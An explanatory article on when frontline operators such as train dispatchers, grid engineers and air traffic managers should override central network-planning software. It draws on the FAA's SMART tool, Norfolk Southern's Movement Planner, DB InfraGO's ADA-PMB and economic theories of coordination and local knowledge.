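# When frontline staff should keep the power to override AI systems that coordinate whole networks

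## What is frontline override, and what changes when one system plans for the whole network?

Frontline override is the power to replace or block an instruction from the software that plans for a whole network. The person who holds this power, the frontline operator, runs one part of the network and may be a train dispatcher, a power grid control room engineer, a floor trader, or a charge nurse, who runs a hospital ward during a shift. The software is a central coordinator, whether it uses AI or older methods. It produces a network plan, a set of linked instructions for every part of the network.

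On 21 September 2026 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs the country's air traffic control, introduced a coordinator of this sort for flights at the three large airports around Washington. The system, called SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories), combines about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and controller staffing. It predicts where traffic will exceed capacity and recommends other routes and departure times before congestion builds.

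On 10 November the FAA announced that SMART had helped to reroute 180 flights since the launch, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel per flight, as Ryan reported in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (2026). The agency was also extending the system to all 22 air route traffic control centres, which handle aircraft between airports. The number of rerouted flights is still small, at fewer than four a day over 50 days. The average savings also cover only those flights and don't measure the effect on the traffic around them.

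More than two dozen members of Congress asked the FAA on 9 October to suspend the Washington rollout until it answered questions about safety evaluation, training and oversight. They wanted details of a planned 90-day evaluation and of the standards SMART would have to meet before it went national. The national extension came 50 days after the launch, and Ryan noted that the announcement did not answer the questions about testing and training.

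FAA specialists in Washington review SMART's data and send recommendations to the agency's Command Center in Warrenton, Virginia, which passes them to the facilities that control the affected airspace. Local managers there decide whether to act, according to Pope (2026), in *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool to all 22 US en route centers*. If they accept a reroute, it goes to the airline, which can also decline it. Controllers remain responsible for separation, the safe distance between aircraft. The FAA's public description of the system, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, presents it as a planning layer alongside the existing systems.

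People do use the power to refuse, though not often. *Atlanta one of first to see new AI air traffic control tool* (Hurt, 2026) reports that, according to Delta Air Lines, FAA facilities in the Atlanta area accepted 50 of 58 recommendations from SMART, which reached them in October. The compliance rate, meaning the share of a coordinator's instructions that operators carry out unchanged, was therefore 86%. We can't tell from this count whether the eight refusals were good decisions.

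### The planning loop

A central coordinator works in a loop. It first reads the state of the network, such as where the trains or aircraft are, how much current each power line carries, and which staff are on shift. It then predicts the next minutes or hours and checks for conflicts, such as two trains that need the same stretch of track or a power line that will soon exceed its limit. It computes instructions that remove the conflicts at the lowest total cost and issues them. Then it takes new readings and plans again, because a train may have been delayed or the wind may have dropped in the meantime.

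The third step makes the plan a network plan. The coordinator chooses instructions x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, one for each part of the network, to minimise a total cost C(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) within limits that the parts share. The best value of x₁ therefore depends on all the others. An instruction that looks poor at one junction may make room for a train at another forty kilometres away, but the dispatcher who receives it usually sees only the first junction.

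The dispatcher may also know something the coordinator doesn't. C includes only the costs its designers put into it, and the readings include only what sensors and databases supply. Local information is what people on the spot know and the coordinator doesn't, such as that a crew is still working beside the track or that a patient is sicker than the chart suggests. Most disputes about override are about whether what the coordinator misses matters more in a given case than what the frontline worker misses.

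Without a central coordinator, airlines and controllers in US airspace have traditionally negotiated bad-weather reroutes by voice, one flight at a time, under time pressure and with no shared picture of the available routes. NASA's *Digital Flight Rerouting Capability* describes a four-year trial of software to replace this process in the airspace of North Texas and Houston. The software picked out flights that could usefully take another route and handled the messages between airline dispatchers and controllers. At one Houston facility, it found 3,870 candidates in fiscal 2025, and the airlines approved 62% of them, about 2,400.

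NASA estimates that each rerouted flight saved close to an hour of delay. That hour is a total for all the metropolitan area's traffic, so much of the saving presumably went to other aircraft waiting for the same runways and routes. If so, an airline that turns down a reroute gives up time savings for others as well as for itself.

Many of the 2,400 approved reroutes were probably never flown. At nearly an hour saved per reroute, they would have cut more delay at one facility than the 1,800 hours a year that NASA projects for the ten largest terminal areas combined. The approval rate also doesn't show why the other 38% of candidates were not approved. An airline dispatcher may have known that the crew was near the end of its legal working hours, or may have been too busy to look.

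### Stops and local re-planning

An override is any action by a person that replaces or blocks an instruction from the central coordinator. A stop is an override in which the operator halts or refuses an action without choosing a new plan. In local re-planning, the operator replaces the coordinator's choice with their own.

Suppose a plan sends a freight train through a junction at 10:04. At 10:02 a track worker radios the dispatcher that the maintenance crew has not cleared the line, and the dispatcher sets the signal to red. This override is a stop. The train waits, and the coordinator's next update to the plan accounts for the stopped train. If the dispatcher instead keeps the train moving by routing it around the crew on a platform track, the override is local re-planning. The coordinator may have assigned that platform to a commuter train at 10:09, and the dispatcher may have no way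 of seeing that.

Stopping a train and rerouting it require different knowledge. To stop the train, the dispatcher needs to know only that something is wrong at the junction, which a person on the spot knows best. To reroute it, the dispatcher also needs to know what is free elsewhere, and for how long. A stopped train still occupies track that other trains need, but stopping it leaves the next decision to the coordinator.

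SMART leaves room for both stopping and re-planning. A facility manager who declines a reroute stops the change, and the flight keeps its existing route. A controller who turns a rerouted aircraft away from another one re-plans locally, with seconds or minutes to do it. The distinction is less clear when doing nothing also has consequences. An aircraft cannot halt in mid-air, and a grid engineer who refuses to switch a line off has in effect chosen to keep it loaded.

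### What control rooms have in common

Dispatchers, grid engineers and air traffic supervisors follow separate rulebooks, but their decisions have a similar structure. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures*, compared scenarios from five network operators: the grid companies RTE and TenneT, the German and Swiss railways, and Portugal's air navigation service. The comparison came out of a joint workshop with the companies, which employ several of the authors. It offers the considered view of people who know the control rooms, but it does not measure performance.

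They found that in all three industries, several people decide at once, some planning hours ahead and some reacting within minutes. The number of possible actions is very large and grows with the network. Forecasts are uncertain, and goals conflict. For example, a supervisor who lets more aircraft into a sector gains capacity but adds to the controllers' workload. Operators cope by alternating between looking for possible actions (exploration) and checking them against the system's limits and goals (validation). Grid engineers now do much of this by hand, trying one change after another in a simulator and looking at each result. An AI assistant could take either role, proposing a plan for the engineer to check against local information or checking a plan that the engineer proposes.

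Mussi and colleagues also set out a simple quantity that governs how much checking is possible. Every decision has a "last time to decide", after which an action can no longer take effect before the deadline:

last time to decide = deadline − lead time of the action

Suppose an overload alarm sounds at 14:00, and the line will heat up and disconnect automatically at 14:20. If a power station needs twelve minutes to reduce its output, the engineer must give the order by 14:08, which leaves eight minutes for the software to compute a plan and for a person to examine it. If a one-minute switching operation would also relieve the line, the engineer has until 14:19, which leaves nineteen minutes. SMART has more time because it does much of its work before departure. That is probably why so many people can handle its recommendations.

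The harm a bad plan can do varies by industry. On the railways in the study, the signalling system is independent of the rescheduling system, so a poor rescheduling decision can delay trains but cannot put two of them on a collision course. Under SMART, the controllers' responsibility for separation provides a similar safeguard. Power grids lack such a clear division between planning and protection, because automatic protection saves an overloaded line by disconnecting it, which pushes its current onto neighbouring lines. Mussi and colleagues give the example of an engineer who trusts the software too much in an emergency and omits a manual step, which could cause cascading failures and a widespread blackout.

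### What happens if nobody acts

How much effort an override takes depends mostly on what happens when the person does nothing. In advisory mode, the coordinator recommends an action, and nothing happens unless a person acts. SMART works this way, as does the arrangement Mussi and colleagues call "management by consent", in which the software carries out the action itself, but only after a person approves it. A manager who dislikes a reroute can refuse it with almost no effort by leaving it alone.

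Under default execution, the plan goes ahead unless a person intervenes, so the operator has to notice a bad instruction, work out why it is bad and block it in time. In Atlanta, where the system was advisory, managers had to act on 50 of the 58 recommendations and could let the other eight lapse. Under default execution, the same judgements would have required eight interventions, each against a deadline, and any instruction that nobody had time to read would also have gone through. The 86% compliance rate, which in advisory mode records 50 decisions to agree, could then have included many instructions that nobody had decided to accept.

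Full automation leaves people no chance to intervene before a decision takes effect. The software detects the problem, decides what to do and does it, and people review the outcome afterwards. In the highly automated form of train rescheduling that Mussi and colleagues describe, supervisors adjust settings, such as which trains have priority or how long a delay must be before it counts. Those settings affect later instructions. A supervisor who objects to the current instruction has little choice but to take the system out of service, which is far more drastic than refusing one reroute.

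If the grid engineer is still unsure at 14:08, the last time to decide, the power station keeps running at full output in advisory mode, but under default execution the order goes out. Advisory mode protects the network against a wrong instruction but exposes it to a slow or distracted operator, and default execution does the reverse. Which is safer depends on how often the coordinator is wrong, how often the operator is late, and how bad each mistake would be. Rules such as the EU's AI Act increasingly require human oversight, but Mussi and colleagues consider it an open question how much is feasible in practice.

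The design of the screen also affects which overrides are easy. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes advisories that an operator can accept, reject or modify. If the only buttons are accept and reject, the easy override is a stop. Adding a modify button makes local re-planning just as easy, whether or not the operator can see how the change will affect the rest of the network.

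### Evidence from older software

Much of the evidence about override concerns conventional optimisation software, in which engineers specify the costs and limits and a solver searches for the best plan. Systems that learn from data are newer to control rooms. Leyli-abadi and colleagues wrote in 2025 that railway traffic management still relied heavily on operations research, the mathematics of planning and scheduling, and that AI decision support in transmission grid control rooms was "still in its infancy". GridOptions, one of the first such tools, offers engineers several plans for relieving congested lines over the coming 24 hours, and the engineers choose a plan and carry it out themselves. SMART has been running only since September 2026.

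Older findings about how changes spread through a plan and how much effort an override takes should carry over well to AI coordinators, because the conflict between operator and plan does not depend on how the software works out the plan. A dispatcher who moves one train disturbs the rest of a linked plan whether a solver or a neural network produced it. When the plan takes effect unless the operator intervenes, the operator also has the same few minutes to act in either case.

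Findings about whether staff or software is more often right carry over less well, because they depend on what information the software lacked at the time. A coordinator with 200 streams of data will lack different information from one that reads only train positions and a timetable. An engineer can check a conventional solver's objective and constraints to see why it held a train. That check may not be possible with a learned system, which makes it harder for the operator to tell an error from a good instruction whose reason lies elsewhere in the network.

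## Why can a sensible local decision make the whole network worse?

A small example with invented figures shows when a dispatcher who reorders trains does the network more harm than good, and how sure the dispatcher needs to be before overriding the AI.

### Two trains and one track

A stretch of single track takes 10 minutes to cross, and only one train can use it at a time. Freight train A is ready at the west end at minute 0. Passenger train B is due at the east end at minute 2. Under the network plan, B goes first and clears the track at minute 12, so A waits 12 minutes.

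The dispatcher sees a freight train, A, standing beside an empty track and sends it. A clears the section at minute 10, by which time train B has waited 8 minutes. The plan would have caused 12 minutes of delay, so on this stretch of track alone the override saves 4 minutes. But B misses its slot at the next junction and loses another 10 minutes there. Its late passage also delays two other trains by 5 minutes each. The total delay is 8 + 10 + 5 + 5 = 28 train-minutes (one train-minute is one train delayed by one minute), which is 16 more than under the plan.

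Now suppose that B is running 20 minutes late. A colleague up the line has phoned to tell the dispatcher, but the coordinator still shows B as on time. B will reach the east end at minute 22 and clear the track at minute 32. If the dispatcher follows the plan, A waits for 32 minutes. If A goes first, it clears the track 12 minutes before B arrives, and neither train waits for the other. B has missed its slot at the junction in either case, so that loss doesn't count for or against the override.

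| Delay that depends on the order of the trains, in train-minutes | Follow the plan (B first) | Override (A first) | Effect of the override |
|---|---|---|---|
| B is on time | 12 | 28 | 16 lost |
| B is 20 minutes late | 32 | 0 | 32 saved |

### How sure the dispatcher needs to be

Let p be the chance that the local information is right, G the gain from overriding if it is, and L the loss to the network if it isn't. On average, an override gains p × G and loses (1 − p) × L, so the dispatcher should override when

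p × G > (1 − p) × L, which is the same as p > L / (G + L).

Here G is 32 and L is 16, so the break-even value of p is 16/48, or 1/3. At that value, following the plan and overriding it both lose 18.7 train-minutes on average. The dispatcher can therefore be right to send A even if he or she thinks B is probably on time.

The threshold depends a good deal on the circumstances. If B's missed slot delayed ten other trains instead of two, L would rise to 56 and the break-even p to 64%. A faster planning loop also raises the threshold. If the coordinator detected B's absence at minute 5, it would release A then, so the override would save only 5 minutes and the dispatcher would need to be at least 76% sure.

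Dispatchers can't see most of L. A dispatcher who sees only the single track calculates that sending A first saves 4 minutes even when B is on time, so overriding seems worthwhile at any value of p. A dispatcher can therefore judge the local facts correctly and still override too often. How large L is on real railways, and how well people judge p, would have to be measured.

### Telling the coordinator instead

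Instead of overriding the plan after the phone call, the dispatcher could enter B's delay into the system and let the coordinator plan again. If there is time for that, the network does at least as well as it would with the override, and usually better.

The reason is that an override changes one instruction, x₁, and leaves x₂ to xₙ as they were. A coordinator that has the new fact can choose any combination of instructions, including the dispatcher's own choice with everything else unchanged. The cheapest combination can't cost more than one particular combination:

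lowest C(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) given the fact ≤ C(dispatcher's x₁, old x₂, …, old xₙ) given the fact.

Reporting that B is late will often cause less delay than an override, because the coordinator can then give B's slot at the junction to another train, while the override leaves it empty. A report also offers some protection against a mistaken phone call, because the coordinator can check it against B's last recorded position and keep A waiting if B is on time.

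Suppose re-planning takes 2 minutes. If the call comes at minute −5, the new plan is ready before A is, so reporting causes no delay. If the call comes at minute 0, A leaves at minute 2, so reporting loses 2 minutes when the information is right. With p at 80%, reporting loses 1.6 minutes on average, provided the coordinator's check catches the error when the information is wrong. Overriding loses 3.2 minutes on average (a 20% chance of losing 16). With p at 95%, reporting loses 1.9 minutes on average and overriding loses 0.8, so the dispatcher does better to send A at once.

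This argument holds only if the coordinator can take in the fact, its objective covers what is at stake, and the person reporting the fact is truthful. Economists have argued about versions of these conditions since the 1940s, mostly as they apply to firms and whole economies.

### Knowledge that never reaches the centre

The classic case for local decisions comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument against central planning in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). Hayek wrote that no single mind ever has all the facts needed to find the best use of an economy's resources, which would otherwise be a problem of pure logic. Much of what matters is "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", such as a machine that stands idle, a ship about to sail half empty, or a surplus stock that could fill a gap in supply.

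Hayek thought that statistics could not convey local knowledge to a central authority, because statisticians lump together things that differ in location and quality, and a decision may depend on those differences. Conditions also change daily. He concluded that the planner has to leave some decisions to the "man on the spot".

Hayek's point about local knowledge supports the dispatcher, but he added that the "man on the spot" also needs enough outside information to fit his decision into the larger pattern. In a market, prices supply that information. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and buyers everywhere use less of it, though hardly any of them know whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for the metal.

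A railway could try something similar by showing dispatchers how much delay each minute of a train's waiting adds across the network. In the example, B's 8-minute wait adds 28 train-minutes, or 3.5 per minute, while each minute A waits adds 1. A dispatcher with those two numbers would compare 8 × 3.5 = 28 with 12 × 1 = 12 and correctly leave A standing, without needing to know that the junction exists. After the phone call, the comparison becomes 0 against 32, and the dispatcher would correctly let A go.

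It works less well in between, because missing a slot adds a lot of delay at once. If B could wait 3 minutes and still make its slot, the wait would add only 3 minutes of delay, but the price would count it as 10.5. Timetables are full of such jumps, so Hayek's mechanism probably suits the tin market better than it suits railways.

Hayek's point about statistics has also lost some force since 1945. His planner had totals and averages, while a modern coordinator can use the position of each aircraft or train. But people on the spot still know facts that the coordinator lacks, either because nobody thought to measure them or because they have so far been passed on only by telephone.

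### Rules agreed in advance

Hayek relied on prices to coordinate separate decisions. The economist Jacob Marschak introduced a different approach in *Elements for a Theory of Teams* (1955) and developed it with Roy Radner in a 1972 book on the economic theory of teams. Radner (2018) defines a team as a group of decision-makers who have common interests and beliefs but control different decisions and may act on different information.

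Arrow (1982), in *Team Theory and Decentralized Resource Allocation*, set out the general problem. Some facts are unknown, but everyone agrees on how likely each possibility is. Each team member will learn some of the facts and then make one decision. Before anyone learns anything, a designer gives each member a rule for choosing an action based on what that member will know. The designer chooses all the rules together to get the best result on average.

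For the single track, one such rule might be "send A first if B is at least 8 minutes late". If B is that late, it reaches the east end at minute 10 or later, after A has cleared the section, so the dispatcher can apply the rule without asking anyone. The dispatcher still makes the decision locally, using a rule written with the whole network in mind.

In Arrow's example, a product needs one unit of each of several resources. Each manager knows only the stock of one resource and must divide it between the joint product and a less valuable use elsewhere. Arrow proved that the best rule is for every manager to commit stock to the joint product up to the same fixed amount and divert the rest. This can look odd to an individual manager, because the rule can send stock to the less valuable use.

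Suppose there are two resources, each with a stock equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. A unit of the product is worth 1, and a unit of either resource is worth 0.25 in its other use. Arrow's formula then gives a ceiling of 50. Raising the ceiling from 50 by one more unit has a one-in-four chance of yielding another unit of product, because both managers must have the stock, so the average gain is 0.25. The average loss is also 0.25, because each manager has an even chance of giving up a unit worth 0.25 in its other use.

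A manager with 80 units should therefore divert 30 of them, though the joint product is the better use. If the other manager also has 80, the team earns 15 less than it could have with full information, because the managers did not communicate. Arrow noted that managers could reduce this loss by sending the centre even a rough signal of their stocks, which the centre would use to compute a new ceiling, and that the designer should weigh the gain against the cost of the signal.

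Sometimes very little communication is enough. *Allocation of Resources in a Team* (Groves and Radner, 1972) compares four arrangements for a resource manager who divides a scarce input among many enterprises: no messages; a single exchange in which the manager sends a price and each enterprise replies with a demand; full reports from every enterprise to the centre; and complete information for everybody. The single exchange did exactly as well as full reports, and its percentage shortfall against complete information shrank towards zero as the number of enterprises grew.

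Groves and Radner suggested picturing the managers as computers in an automated control system with limited communication channels, which is close to how a network coordinator and its local controllers now work. For the dispatcher, the result suggests that one well-chosen number, such as B's expected arrival time, may be as useful as a long explanation. But the result assumes that output follows a quadratic formula and that local surprises are independent of one another. The second assumption fails when a storm slows every train at once, which is also when dispatchers are likely to have the most to report.

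Groves and Radner's result also conflicts with Hayek's view that a price lets people pursue their own ends and still serve the whole. They too found prices useful as messages, but in their model the best decisions do not maximise each enterprise's profit at any single price common to all. Managers must follow the team's rule even when it lowers their own enterprise's profit. This requirement is workable in team theory because the theory assumes a common goal, which is also why, as Groves pointed out in separate work on incentives, a standard team has no incentive problem.

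### Repairing one part of an imperfect plan

Moving a freight train that is waiting beside an empty track may not improve the network, even though the wait looks like waste. The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed why in 1956 with their theory of the second best. The best possible arrangement of an economy satisfies a set of conditions, one for each market. If something prevents one condition from being met, satisfying the others is in general no longer the best course. According to Lipsey in *Generality Versus Context Specificity*, the theory covers the maximising of any objective. It therefore applies to minutes of delay as much as to economic welfare.

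Lipsey (2012), in *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory*, calculated the effects of taxes in a model economy with three goods. One good carries a 10% tax that nobody can remove, another carries a tax that the government can change, and the third is untaxed. The best level for the changeable tax would be zero if the fixed tax didn't exist, but with the fixed tax it is 4.6%. Abolishing a changeable tax of up to 9.6% makes the community worse off. If the fixed tax is 100%, abolishing a changeable tax of up to 61% does harm. The changeable tax was partly offsetting the distortion from the fixed tax, much as A's wait was protecting B's slot at the junction.

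Under the theory of the second best, a change that looks right in one market can make things worse overall when prices elsewhere are wrong, so judging it requires knowing how the parts of the economy are connected. Hayek was more optimistic about small adjustments. He thought it remarkable enough that people who respond to a price rise by using less tin "move in the right direction", even if the result was imperfect.

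Once an override has sent A first, the coordinator's remaining instructions no longer fit the situation, and following them may add to the damage. If the coordinator learns at once that A has moved, it may be able to rearrange the junction and spare the two other trains. The total would then be 18 train-minutes instead of 28. That is still worse than the 12 under the original plan, but it avoids most of the loss from the override.

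The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued in 1977 that people who have no idea which way to move should keep to the textbook condition in each market. Ng assumed that each further step away from the best setting does more damage than the last, so a blind step loses more when it is wrong than it gains when it is right. Lipsey replied that this is an argument for leaving things as they are, because the same arithmetic applies from any starting point. Lipsey also doubted the assumption, because even a ruinous tax on peanuts can't reduce a community's welfare to zero. The damage must therefore level off at some distance from the best setting, where a blind step gains on average.

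A dispatcher with no local information has good reason to follow the plan. The coordinator has already chosen the best option it could find, so a change made without new knowledge will probably make things worse. That reason is weaker if the coordinator's data about the network is badly wrong, because its plan may then be far from the best one.

### When people shade their reports

The case for reporting assumed that the dispatcher tells the truth, but people responsible for one part of a network may have reasons to exaggerate. *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* (Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek, 2008) models a firm with this problem.

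The firm has two divisions, and each must make a decision, d₁ or d₂. Each division's local conditions, θ₁ or θ₂, call for a particular decision, and only its own manager knows them. The profit of the first division is a constant minus two losses:

(d₁ − θ₁)² + δ(d₁ − d₂)².

A division loses profit when its decision suits local conditions poorly and when it is out of step with the other division. The number δ measures how much coordination matters. Each manager gives a weight λ, between one half and one, to their own division's profit and the remaining weight to the other's. Headquarters cares about both divisions equally, but it can't see the local conditions, θ₁ and θ₂, so it relies on what the managers tell it.

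Suppose that δ, the importance of coordination, is 1. The first manager cares only about their own division, whose conditions call for a decision of 10, and everyone expects the other division's conditions to call for 0. If headquarters believed an honest report of 10, it would compromise and set d₁ at 6, so the manager would rather have it believe 15. If δ rises to 4, headquarters compromises more, and the manager would like it to believe 18. Headquarters expects this exaggeration and discounts what it hears. As a result, managers can convey only rough ranges, and the ranges grow coarser as coordination matters more.

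If the two managers instead talk to each other and then decide for themselves, the pattern reverses, and they have less reason to exaggerate as δ grows. The same manager would like the other to believe 30 when δ is 1, but only 22.5 when δ is 4. This is because each manager is more willing to adjust to the other when a mismatch does more harm. Managers still reveal more to headquarters than to each other, but the difference shrinks as δ grows.

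A strong need for coordination therefore does not by itself justify central control. If managers are only mildly biased, with λ above one half but below 17/28 (about 61%), local decisions do better however strong the need for coordination is, at any finite δ above zero. Local decisions also do better when δ is small, however biased the managers are. Central control does better only when the need for coordination and the bias are both large.

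Alonso and colleagues thus drop team theory's assumption of a common goal, which makes bias the main thing to examine. A dispatcher whose bonus depends on delays in one district has a high λ. A dispatcher whom the railway judges by delay across the whole network has a λ close to one half, and can more safely have both the power to decide and the coordinator's trust.

Two features of the model limit how far its result applies to control rooms. Headquarters has no information of its own, whereas a rail coordinator can check a claim about B's position against track sensors, though perhaps not a claim that the platform is dangerously crowded. The local managers also always talk before they act, so the result does not support a dispatcher who sends A first without telling anyone at the junction.

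### Slack and surprise

While the economists compare average results, the sociologist Charles Perrow was concerned with disasters. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he sorted technologies by how tightly coupled and how complex they are. A tightly coupled system has little slack, so one event quickly leads to the next. In a complex system, parts affect each other in ways that nobody planned or can easily see. Perrow argued that tightly coupled systems need central control because there is no time for local improvisation, while complex systems need people on the spot who are free to investigate and respond. A system with both properties needs both kinds of control, and Perrow doubted that any organisation could fully provide them together.

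Changing only the coupling can reverse the answer in the single-track example. If B's slot at the junction had 8 minutes of slack, B would still make it after letting A through. The override would then cause 8 train-minutes of delay against the plan's 12, and the dispatcher's first impression that it saves 4 minutes would be correct. The dispatcher makes the same local judgement in both versions, and it is wrong only when the timetable has too little slack to absorb the delay.

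Perrow's pessimism conflicts with Marschak and Radner's team theory, in which a designer can combine central and local control by writing the right rules beforehand, provided the designer can list the possibilities and attach a probability to each. In Perrow's complex systems, nobody has listed the dangerous combinations of failures, so no rule covers them and the coordinator may have no way to represent what the operator reports.

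The break-even rule still helps there, because it sets different thresholds for different overrides. Suppose a dispatcher suspects that a maintenance crew is on the track, and count a fatal collision as equivalent to 10,000 train-minutes of delay. If stopping the train needlessly causes 12 train-minutes of delay, stopping is worthwhile when the chance that the dispatcher is right exceeds about 0.12%. If the dispatcher instead wants to save 32 train-minutes with an improvised route that could cause a loss of 10,000, the chance of being right must exceed 99.7%. The threshold for stopping is so low because a halted train is safe. Where halting is also dangerous, as it is for an aircraft in flight or a loaded power line, L is large whether the operator halts or continues, and the rule helps much less.

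## What happens when train dispatchers depart from the computer's plan?

Norfolk Southern, a freight railroad in the eastern United States, tracks how often its dispatchers override the planning software. Those records could show how much delay an override causes further down the line. The railroad has made public only the network-wide gains and a manager's remark about compliance.

### Norfolk Southern's Movement Planner

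On single track, two trains travelling in opposite directions can get past each other only where one can wait on a siding. Railroads call this a meet, and they call it a pass when a fast train overtakes a slow one.

Suppose an eastbound train at mile 0 and a westbound train at mile 60 are heading toward each other, each travelling at 30 miles an hour, with sidings at miles 20 and 35. If they meet at mile 35, the westbound train arrives first and waits 20 minutes. If they meet at mile 20, the eastbound train waits 40 minutes. Meeting at mile 35 means less waiting, but the planner may choose mile 20 if the westbound train is carrying containers to a terminal that charges for lateness. The choice also affects when both trains reach their next meets.

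Movement Planner, which Norfolk Southern developed with General Electric (GE), makes these choices up to 12 hours ahead. Worrell's *Dispatcher's delight* describes how it combines data on train numbers, freight volume, track maintenance, locomotive power and track layout with the railroad's business rules, such as priority for container trains. It then uses rules of thumb to search for a plan, improves parts of it and reverses earlier choices where necessary. This quickly produces a good plan, though not always the best one.

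A second program, Auto Router, carries out the plan by moving the switches and setting the signals, but dispatchers can override it. This looks like default execution. The Association of American Railroads' *Freight Rail Dispatching Technology & Network Management* describes something closer to advisory mode for the US industry as a whole, in which software suggests routes and train sequences and dispatchers use these suggestions to make decisions.

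Norfolk Southern and GE presented their results in 2017 as finalists for the Edelman Award, a prize for applied operations research. Average train speed had risen by 2 miles an hour, saving over $400 million a year, according to INFORMS's *RailConnect 360 Revolutionizes Approach to Train Scheduling*. The number of crews who reached their legal limit on working hours before finishing a trip had fallen by 60%. Freight trains, which had arrived 100 minutes late on average, now arrived 8 minutes early. INFORMS's *A Novel Movement Planning Algorithm for Dispatching Trains* puts the increase in speed at over 10%, which fits a typical starting speed of about 20 miles an hour.

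INFORMS also gives a rule of thumb that each extra mile an hour saves a large railroad over $200 million a year. The claimed $400 million saving is twice that, so it was probably calculated from the rule rather than measured separately.

The speed gain comes from a before-and-after comparison, and Norfolk Southern changed its dispatch system as well as adding the planner. It finished replacing a mix of older dispatch systems with a single new one in October 2013, and the last division received Movement Planner the following February. The new dispatch system took over many of the dispatchers' manual tasks and helped maintenance crews find quiet periods for their work. Some of the gain may have come from those changes.

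### Does compliance make trains faster?

Charlie Turnipseed, the railroad's manager of dispatch planning systems, told Worrell that "as Movement Planner compliance increases, so do schedule adherence and velocity". This correlation could arise even if overrides had no effect on speed.

Suppose that on quiet days dispatchers carry out 95% of the computer's instructions and trains average 24 miles an hour, while on busy days the figures are 75% and 18. Suppose also that overriding makes no difference to speed on either kind of day. A division where eight days in ten are quiet will report 91% compliance and 22.8 miles an hour. A division where only two days in ten are quiet will report 79% and 19.2. The difference of 3.6 miles an hour comes entirely from the traffic, though it looks like an effect of compliance. The figures would be the same even if overrides had helped on busy days, say by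 raising the average speed from 17 to 18.

When trains run as predicted, dispatchers have little reason to change the plan. When a locomotive breaks down, the breakdown both slows trains and makes the plan out of date, so low speed and low compliance are likely to appear together.

A fairer test would compare days with similar traffic on the same division. Better still, an analyst could take each override from the log and simulate both the dispatcher's choice and the computer's from that moment on. Turnipseed's remark, as Worrell reports it, doesn't refer to either kind of test.

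Even if more compliance does raise average speed, some overrides may be worth having. If 90 out of 100 overrides lost 10 minutes each and the other 10 saved an hour each, the net loss would be 300 minutes. Banning all 100 would save those 300 minutes, but preventing only the 90 bad ones would save 900. Turnipseed said that some of the planner's moves seem counter-intuitive to more experienced dispatchers and that younger ones are "more in tune with it". The experienced dispatchers may be slow to trust a good plan, or they may know things that the planner doesn't, and a compliance rate can't distinguish between these explanations.

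### The German pilot

DB InfraGO, which runs most of Germany's rail network, is testing a dispatching assistant called ADA-PMB, described in *DB InfraGO’s Automated Dispatching Assistant ADA-PMB* (Zieger and Richta, 2025). The software takes a snapshot of train positions, closed tracks and routes already set, and looks for the plan with the least delay at passenger and freight customers' stops, allowing for train priorities. It often plans only 20 minutes ahead, because too much changes after that. The solver has 60 seconds to find a plan, and the software uses the result only if it is provably within 10% of the best possible plan.

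Machine learning has a small part in this, suggesting where the solver should start its search but not choosing the plan. DB InfraGO must treat competing train companies equally, and Zieger and Richta thought equal treatment would be hard to prove with a model whose outputs nobody can explain.

ADA-PMB is advisory, and when Zieger and Richta wrote their paper, following its advice took some work. The dispatcher read a recommendation in a separate window, found the trains in the main control system and telephoned the signal setter, who controls the signals in a smaller area. Zieger and Richta report that some recommendations went unused as a result, especially when there were many conflicts at once. Compliance in Germany thus fell in difficult traffic partly because dispatchers had no time for the telephone calls, which makes the quiet-day explanation of Norfolk Southern's figures more plausible.

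Richta (2025) reported results for recommendations on the order in which trains should join a line around Frankfurt. Staff followed 7,183 recommendations (70%) and did not follow 3,048. Trains that ran as recommended gained about 100 seconds against the timetable on average. The effect varied widely and was weak at Frankfurt's main station.

The 100 seconds isn't a reliable measure of the delay each refusal caused. If staff followed the advice mainly when they had time to telephone, they followed it in calmer periods, when trains recover more easily anyway. Some dispatchers would also have chosen the same order without the software.

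Some of the refusals were probably right. ADA-PMB doesn't account for whether two trains need the same crew or vehicles, partly because it lacks the data. A dispatcher who knows that the driver of a late train is due to drive a second train afterwards has good reason to reject a plan that sends the second train first.

DB InfraGO intends to build ADA-PMB into the dispatchers' main screens by the end of 2027, according to Trackopedia's *DB InfraGO deploys AI-based scheduling assistant ADA-PMB*. In the design that Zieger and Richta describe, a dispatcher clicks to accept a recommendation, and the signal setter then accepts or rejects it. The two need to talk only if they disagree. Staff will probably follow more recommendations, even if the recommendations are no better, because agreeing will no longer require a call.

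The effect of ADA-PMB on the country's punctuality is unknown. Deutsche Bahn, the parent company, credits a package of measures with adding one percentage point to long-distance punctuality in 2025, against a target of 1.5. The package includes better management of bottlenecks, an extra minute of slack and higher speeds, and there is no separate figure for ADA-PMB.

### Six signallers in a simulator

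An experiment can hold the traffic constant. In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson tested six signallers from a large London signal box on a training simulator of the area they controlled every day. Each had at least five years' experience at that box.

Each signaller ran the same half-hour of the timetable three times. In the manual condition, he set every route himself. With auto-routes, the system sent trains along fixed paths he had chosen, and he handled any train that needed a different one. With Automatic Route Setting (ARS), the software read the timetable, set the routes and decided which train went first when two conflicted. Halfway through each run, the researchers closed a platform at a busy station.

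The simulator scored each run against the timetable, and the signallers rated their workload every two minutes on a nine-point scale.

| Level of automation | Average score | Standard deviation of scores | Workload before the closure | Workload after the closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARS (high) | 84.8% | 1.9 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| Auto-routes (medium) | 81.8% | 5.0 | 3.3 | 4.4 |
| Manual (low) | 75.2% | 4.0 | 4.4 | 5.5 |

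Workload rose most under ARS, by nearly two points compared with just over one at the other levels. The signallers had been watching, and suddenly had to protect the closed platform and route trains around it by hand. Even so, with ARS still setting routes for trains elsewhere in the area, they rated their work after the closure as lighter than manual signalling before it.

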